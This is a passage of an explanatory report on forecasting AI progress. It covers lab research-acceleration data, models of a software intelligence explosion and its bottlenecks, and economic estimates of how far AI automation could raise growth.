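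A century of progress is a demanding standard in a field as fast as AI. At 15 points a year, it would be 1,500 points on Anthropic's index. The half-year jump in the example above would fall far short of that, though it could easily catch a regulator unprepared. AI Impacts' study is therefore a reason to expect AI to follow some trend most of the time, but not necessarily a gentle one.

### Why code can multiply while progress barely moves

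Anthropic's measures of AI's contribution to its work have grown far more than its measures of results. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over roughly the same period, its models improved about twice as fast as before.

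Claude's share of research can rise just because Claude takes over work from people, even if the company makes no more discoveries than before. The amount of code is also a poor guide to progress, because AI may write longer programs than people would, and engineers may try ideas they would once have dismissed now that code takes less effort to write.

Even useful code is only one input to AI progress. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and AI makes the coding 45 times as fast. A project that took 100 hours would still take 51, so each researcher would finish almost twice as many. Testing new ideas also takes computing power. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone makes research about 1.4 times as fast. Finally, models improve partly because companies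 train them with more computing power. If that accounts for half of progress, faster research speeds up only the other half.

| Step in the example | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Speed of writing code | 45 times |
| Projects finished per researcher | 2.0 times |
| Speed at which training methods improve | 1.4 times |
| Overall speed of AI progress | 1.2 times |

Cotra runs a similar calculation in reverse. She estimates that to double the pace of overall progress with no extra computing, training methods must improve about two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she suggests that AI may now have to multiply Anthropic researchers' labour by about ten. If so, AI must be doing much more than writing their code. Her figure is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally,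 but the match is weak support because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar gap. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with those figures. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), lists lines of code and experiments under "outputs", next to OpenAI's score on a capability index. Only the index measures whether the models got better, because the code and experiments that researchers produce are inputs to the next model.

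### Developers who felt faster

A 2025 METR trial gives reason for particular caution about staff estimates. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

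The result was real but applied to a narrow group of developers, who used tools from early 2025 and needed less help than newcomers because they had worked on their projects for years. METR began a second trial later in 2025. By February 2026, developers from the original trial were finishing tasks about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

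The second trial probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks where it would have helped them most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were too unreliable to show by how much, and it began redesigning the experiment. The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed, but it remains the best evidence that programmers can badly misjudge that effect. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

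### Work that is hard to score

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 3.6-month doubling time comes from tasks with checkable answers.

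In results published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded them by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are almost level on Epoch's index, so an index built from benchmarks can evidently fail to reflect large differences in how useful models are.

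A test on one date can't show how fast models are improving, and a model that falls short of a good employee may still be far better than last year's. Epoch AI would have to repeat the test to find out whether models' performance on real work is improving along with their benchmark scores.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

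A gap of that size doesn't by itself contradict a fast trend. METR's notes report horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, yet METR has found similar exponential growth across different fields. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, which is stronger evidence against them. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI says its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks over that time. If people hand over harder problems as the models improve, success rates at any given task length will rise more slowly than the models' abilities.

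## When AI research could feed on itself

AI already speeds up AI research, but this may not lead to continued acceleration. Each improvement gives researchers better AI but also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. A software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more computer hardware or human researchers, happens only if the first effect outweighs the second. The most useful past data for judging which effect is larger compare how much a technology improved with how much research it took. Data on whether progress accelerated in the past are much less useful for this.

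### The condition for an explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) illustrate the condition with an invented example. A data centre has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to halve the computing power the AI needs, so after two months the data centre has room for two researchers. Ideas then get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more than two papers. If it takes three, the two researchers can write them in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows.

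The usual equation for the production of ideas gives the general rule. With A as the efficiency of AI software and R as research effort, it is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, R equals computing power, C, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

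growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises as A grows if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, growth is exponential.

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Because the doublings keep shortening by the same proportion, infinitely many of them take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, at which point the formula reaches infinity. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, roughly how long Eth and Davidson thought AI software was taking to double in efficiency.

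| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 0 | the same | 5 years | no limit |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 10 years | no limit |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take only ten years even if progress is slowing, so AI can improve very quickly without an explosion. In a faster example from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes a month, and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. The software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

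Companies would also keep buying computers. If computing power (C) grows at a steady rate and β is larger than λ, the growth rate of software efficiency (A) settles at λ/(β − λ) times that of C. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, software efficiency would grow at three times the rate of computing power.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of AI labour rather than of intelligence, since A determines only how many AI researchers a company can run. AI could also become smarter, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

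### Which past data matter

An explosion requires β to be below λ. The finding that ideas get harder to find means only that β is above zero, so it does not rule out an explosion. Computer chips, with β at 0.2 and λ set to 1, would meet the condition. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, λ − β would have been 0.8 and each doubling would have taken 57% as long as the last. The whole American economy, with β above 3, would not meet the condition.

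Past acceleration doesn't settle the question either. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, which rules out an explosion. A company that quadruples its research staff, or uses AI to do the same amount of extra work, will still double its pace at first. But if AI then did all the research on fixed computing power, each doubling would take about 40% longer than the last. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic could be a temporary gain of this kind. A technology can also meet the condition for an explosion without ever having accelerated. Chips improved at a constant rate for four decades because people did the research, and better chips did not automatically produce more researchers.

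Comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew is more informative. In the equation, steady growth in research effort leads to growth in A at λ/β times that rate. If research effort doubles every two years and the technology doubles every year, λ/β is 2. Eth and Davidson call this ratio the returns to software research. It is the number of times the software doubles when the total amount of research doubles, and an explosion requires it to be above 1. If λ is 1, the accelerating and slowing cases in the table have returns of 1.25 and 0.83, which are close enough that a modest error in either growth rate could lead us to mistake one case for the other.

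The equation itself may also be wrong. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that forecasters of AI rely on it too heavily. Research on a given product may get harder until firms replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement, so research as a whole may not get harder. AI researchers might likewise switch to a new kind of model, and data on the old kind would be of little use for predicting how fast the new one could improve.

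### What the estimates show

Eth and Davidson start from studies of several fields. The computing power needed to train image-recognition software halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers and estimated returns of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

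Eth and Davidson think these returns could be up to twice as high after counting improvements to a finished model, such as better prompts and tools, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities. That brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers made most past gains while computing power was growing fast, and some of their methods may have worked only because models kept getting larger. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. Each adjustment is about as large as the uncertainty it is meant to correct, so the final range depends heavily on judgement.

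Tadepalli (2026) collects other published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column of the table is calculated from the central figures, assuming λ is 1.

| Technology | Returns, central estimate | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times as long |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 times |
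| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times |

Language models are the most relevant technology here, and only their range is entirely above 1. That is some evidence for an explosion, but computing power was also growing when those gains were made.

Formal models can make rough guesses look more reliable than they are. A commenter on Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

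### Efficiency and capability

Treating AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the scientist who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that it can do at all.

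An explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, and the pace of research depends on the people doing the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, so it gains no additional AI labour.

The efficiency estimate is a ratio of two growth rates. Tadepalli calculates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading laboratories becomes about 2.4 times as large. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

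To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. People can then also concentrate on the remaining tasks. Eth and Davidson note that once AI does 95% of tasks, people could put twenty times as much effort into each of the others. After allowing for how far progress on some tasks can make up for delays on others, Tadepalli arrives at capability returns of 3.45.

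Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range based on published evidence. Efficiency returns mostly fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. In 49% of the simulations, both were above 1, which produced an explosion. In another 37%, only efficiency returns fell short of 1. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

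Capability probably meets the condition by a smaller margin than the figure of 3.45 suggests. The median in the simulations was 2.01, because for some inputs, most of the plausible values are below his central ones. His estimate of how much work each doubling automates also rests on 15 tasks longer than four hours, all of which a program can score. AI research includes choosing questions to pursue and interpreting unclear results, which AI may take over much more slowly.

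METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1, with the other inputs unchanged. It would not affect efficiency, which is more often the obstacle. In the simulations, uncertainty about how fast time horizons grow contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty about an explosion. Rising time horizons are therefore weak evidence that an explosion is coming, even though they reflect real progress.

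The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to a study of falling prices for open models, which implies that software became about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Using that study alone would put returns at 1.36. Another study found that almost all the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help larger models more. The other changes together made software only 2.6 times as efficient over the whole period, and counting only those would put returns at about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since new methods could still help models of today's size, but it supports Eth and Davidson's worry that progress would slow on fixed hardware.

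Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of research effort. If AI has greatly increased how much each researcher can do, effort has grown faster than headcount, and dividing by headcount overstates returns.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing new training methods can take a lot of computing power. A company might have a million AI researchers but only enough computers to try a small fraction of their proposals. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of his model, but he reports that research inputs grow at about 1.15 a year, rather than 0.86, if they include computing for experiments. That would cut his efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

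Davidson examines the problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists normally apply to workers and machines:

pace of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is labour, both set to 1 at the start. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, adding labour can speed up research only up to a limit, however many researchers there are or however fast they think. The table shows the pace of research when computing power is fixed.

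| ρ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies a maximum speed-up of roughly 2 to 100 times. A study of American manufacturing estimates ρ at −0.4. If that value held for AI research, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

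The speed-ups at AI companies so far can't show which value of ρ is right. Cotra suggests that AI has multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, and at that level the pace is similar whether ρ is −0.4 or 0. The difference becomes large only with far more labour than any company has had.

Davidson gives several reasons why ρ should be higher in AI research than in factories. More efficient software allows more experiments on the same computers. Researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from much smaller ones. OpenAI did this for some properties of GPT-4, using less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also be smarter than human ones, and so choose better experiments and stop failing ones sooner. Studies of factories mostly measure the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter ones. They also typically cover only about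 a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines, so they are weak evidence of what a thousandfold change would do.

He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite these limits, software alone could within a year bring gains equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute.

Much depends on whether small experiments are informative enough. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that labour can easily replace computing when they counted all research computing, but not at all when they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest models.

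Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so companies can run fewer experiments of that size than they could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the number of AI researchers grew rapidly and may have made up for the smaller number of experiments.

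### How long one round of improvement takes

The equation assumes that an improvement helps research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company may first have to train a new model. That took about three months in 2025, according to Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

On his central estimate, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles (λ − β = 0.2). With retraining, halving the length of a whole round also requires halving the training time, which the company can do by using one doubling of efficiency to train faster instead of to train a better model. The pace then doubles after six software doublings. All the doublings together take about 9.2 times as long as the first, instead of 7.7 times, so the explosion lasts roughly 20% longer.

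This assumes that companies gradually shorten training before AI takes over all the research. If the first AI that can do all the research still takes 100 days to train, the delay is much longer. In one of Davidson's simulations, the explosion lasts 16 months with retraining and 5 months without. If the initial training run takes 30 days instead, the explosion lasts 10 months. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training gets faster beforehand or companies find large improvements that don't require retraining, such as better tools for an existing model.

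Ord raises a more basic objection to models that reach infinity. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. If the later rounds instead take a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first round's length, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

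Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the rounds were shrinking, then continue exponentially at a much higher speed, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. If he is right, a mathematical singularity is unlikely but a fast takeoff is still possible. Even if AI only made research a constant ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

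More computers don't always shorten a round of improvement, because some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, applies this point to research in general. In the standard equation for research progress, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed factor, no matter how many researchers there already are. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

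He therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise this limit. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or not happen at all, although automation could still make progress permanently faster. Returns below 1 in past data would still rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, but returns above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

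Training data might also run short. Forethought argues that automating every job with today's methods would take enormous amounts of data, but that AI could first improve itself inside a data centre and then learn other jobs from less data. This argument holds only if AI research itself has enough data. It could run short, for instance, in areas where there is no quick way to tell good results from bad ones.

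### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Over a longer period, AI could also help design better chips and build more of them, and the extra computing power would speed up software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this kind of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

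Hardware growth could make up for a weak software loop. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, for example, software progress slows down on fixed hardware because λ − β is −0.2. But suppose every doubling of software efficiency (A) leads to about 40% more computing power (C). C then grows in proportion to the square root of A, which adds 0.3 to the exponent and raises it to 0.1, so progress accelerates.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5% of research tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The simulation is deliberately simple, and the six-year figure depends on recent trends in AI continuing, so it is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

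Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops that seem more likely to work are also slower. A company can install new software in minutes, but Ord notes that developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Hardware feedback therefore makes eventual acceleration more likely, but it doesn't make a sudden takeoff much more likely.

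### What would narrow the range

Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the most useful thing to measure would be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth by this rate produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

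AI companies could measure efficiency gains better than outsiders, who have to infer them partly from prices. But the gains are informative only when compared with the research that produced them, which now includes work by AI as well as people. The companies would also need to report how much computing power went into experiments, because otherwise gains from more hardware could look like high returns to research.

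Trammell proposes an experiment to test how well research scales with the number of AI researchers. Increasingly large groups of AI agents would get the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. If a thousand agents got little further than a hundred, extra AI labour would be worth much less than most models assume. Keeping the time and the problem the same would separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

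Even precise measurements would cover only the levels of ability AI has already reached, and returns could fall later as AI approaches physical or other limits. Ord suggests governments might also require AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, since acceleration would probably end once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

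## How far faster AI would speed up the economy

Suppose AI does speed up its own development, and can soon do any amount of programming and analysis at almost no cost. Economic output would rise, but perhaps not by much, because a new house also needs land, a permit and someone to put on the roof. The gain depends on how much of the economy's work AI can do, and on how well cheap work can replace work that stays expensive.

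### When half the work becomes free

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one task can replace another. If σ is zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 1 or more, making even one task free allows unlimited output. In between, extra work on one task helps less and less, and the tasks that don't speed up become bottlenecks. The usual formula for combining tasks is

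Y = (Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and aᵢ is the task's weight. If σ is 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

1/Y = Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ

If every Yᵢ starts at 1 and the weights add up to 1, output is also 1. If AI then does half the tasks in unlimited amounts, their terms fall to zero, 1/Y drops to 0.5, and output doubles. If AI does 90% of them, 1/Y drops to 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

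*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to several shares.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 | Yearly growth at σ = 0.5, if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
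| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 0.2% |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 7% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 26% |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even infinitely productive programmers would raise output by only about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up roughly a third of the economy. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by about half if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

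Growth of 7% a year for ten years is far below the rate of about 19% a year that Christiano's test requires for even a slow takeoff. Growth of 26% a year would count as a slow takeoff, because output would double every three years but never within a single year.

Growth would probably be less even than that. If AI took over 9% of the original tasks each year for ten years, output would grow by 10% in the first year, 16% in the fifth and 90% in the tenth, because each 9% would be a larger share of the tasks still left to people. This would still be a slow takeoff, since output would more than double in the four years before the last jump. But someone extrapolating from the first five years would badly underestimate later growth.

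### Slow sectors take over spending

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, expand. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this "cost disease" to AI and suggests that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

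Suppose an economy spends half its income on work that AI can do and half on work that it can't, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5. If AI makes the first kind of work ten times as productive, output rises by 82%. But that work becomes so cheap that it now accounts for only 9% of spending, so a second tenfold improvement raises output by 9%. All further improvements in that work together add 1%.

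A forecaster who multiplied AI's rate of improvement by its current share of the economy would therefore overestimate its later effect. For the same reason, AI software could improve a thousandfold with little effect on growth. This reasoning stops applying once AI can also do the slow work, and Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that growth could explode if AI took over producing both goods and ideas.

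### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as that is cheaper than paying a person. The switch itself brings almost no gain, because the two cost the same then. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than people do. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American businesses' total factor productivity (TFP) from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if existing machines had kept improving.

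That figure depends on a rough measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each period, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be without any acceleration. Growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but extremely slowly. Whether AI eventually does every task or people keep 3% of them forever makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

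In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version has already overshot. It starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, but actual growth averaged about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

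Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes, but AI could automate work faster than either. At the start, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year in the slow version and 4% in the fast one. If AI learned to do most office work within five years, and firms let it, the rate would be many times higher. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

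AI could become dangerous quickly even if economic growth stays slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may hasten the harm, since disabling one essential part of a system is enough to disable the whole. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would add little to output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

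### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review the arguments for growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Their first argument is the loop from Roodman's example, with AI as the extra workers. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimates to account for ideas getting harder to find. Growth still accelerates if a 1% increase in both machines and AI workers raises output by at least 0.68% with technology held fixed.

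A second route to explosive growth needs no new technology. If companies can build AI workers cheaply enough, the workforce grows so fast that output does too. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if the share of output invested is at least

(c / 150,000)^0.7

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does the work of one person. From an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, they put c at about $15,000 at 2023 prices, which requires investing 20% of output. Many countries already do that. But their estimate of the brain's computing could be ten times too low, in which case explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. Hardware has been getting cheaper, with its price halving about every two and a half years.

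Their third argument uses the bottleneck formula but also assumes that people can change jobs. The table above assumes that workers whose tasks become free do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tenth of tasks, ten times as many people work on each. At a σ of 0.5, output then rises a hundredfold rather than tenfold, which over ten years is growth of 58% a year. The actual increase would probably be somewhere between the two, because some people would retrain, but an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

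Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and they describe conditions that could prevent it. If people kept doing a quarter of tasks, for example because nobody trusted AI to make important decisions, and σ were a third, output would rise about eightfold even if workers could move freely into those tasks. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year.

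MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the combined effort should therefore start to grow at roughly AI's rate. They expect this to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If progress had moved at that pace from the start of 1925, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come late that year and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

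The change could be abrupt. If human research effort starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year, while AI research effort starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, the total rises by 14% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third.

This could happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose TFP growth has to rise from 1% a year to 10% a year for a decade. The published version of Bloom and colleagues' study puts β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as TFP rises, at about 3.1 for the whole economy. If researchers didn't duplicate each other's work, the faster growth would then take ten times today's research effort at first and about 190 times by the end. AI effort that grew tenfold each year would reach that level within three years of matching human effort. The need for experiments is a more serious obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the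 fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and much slower progress in drug development and particle physics.

Even a century of progress in a decade would not meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, a rate that multiplies income by 5.4 over a century. Fitting that gain into ten years would mean growth of 18% a year, and would require people and firms to adopt each technology ten times as fast as they used to. "A century in a decade" describes the pace of invention, and judging by past growth, it implies at most a slow takeoff in output.

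### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect far less than this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked several groups to forecast American economic growth, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming it is "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The table gives each group's median forecast for average yearly growth over the five years up to the date shown. The ranges run from the median pessimistic forecast (10th percentile) to the median optimistic one (90th percentile).

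| Group | Number who forecast growth | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 64 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 47 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 35 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 261 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger under that scenario than in their main forecast. The bottleneck formula gives a gain of that size if a fifth of spending becomes free at a σ of 0.5, or two fifths at a σ of 0.3. A 25% gain seems low for a world in which AI had outperformed people at most tasks for twenty years. The economists must be assuming very slow adoption, very tight bottlenecks, or damage from AI that offsets part of the gain. Some of them mentioned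 unrest, war and people leaving the workforce.

Later forecasts are more optimistic but still differ widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They contrast this with what people in the AI industry expect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could bring growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that 30% or more is possible within the decade.

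Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as 100% annual growth, but two doublings in a decade would require only 15% a year. They also note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economics blogger Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20%. One bet is weak evidence of what people generally believe, but 20% is much higher than "extremely unlikely" suggests.

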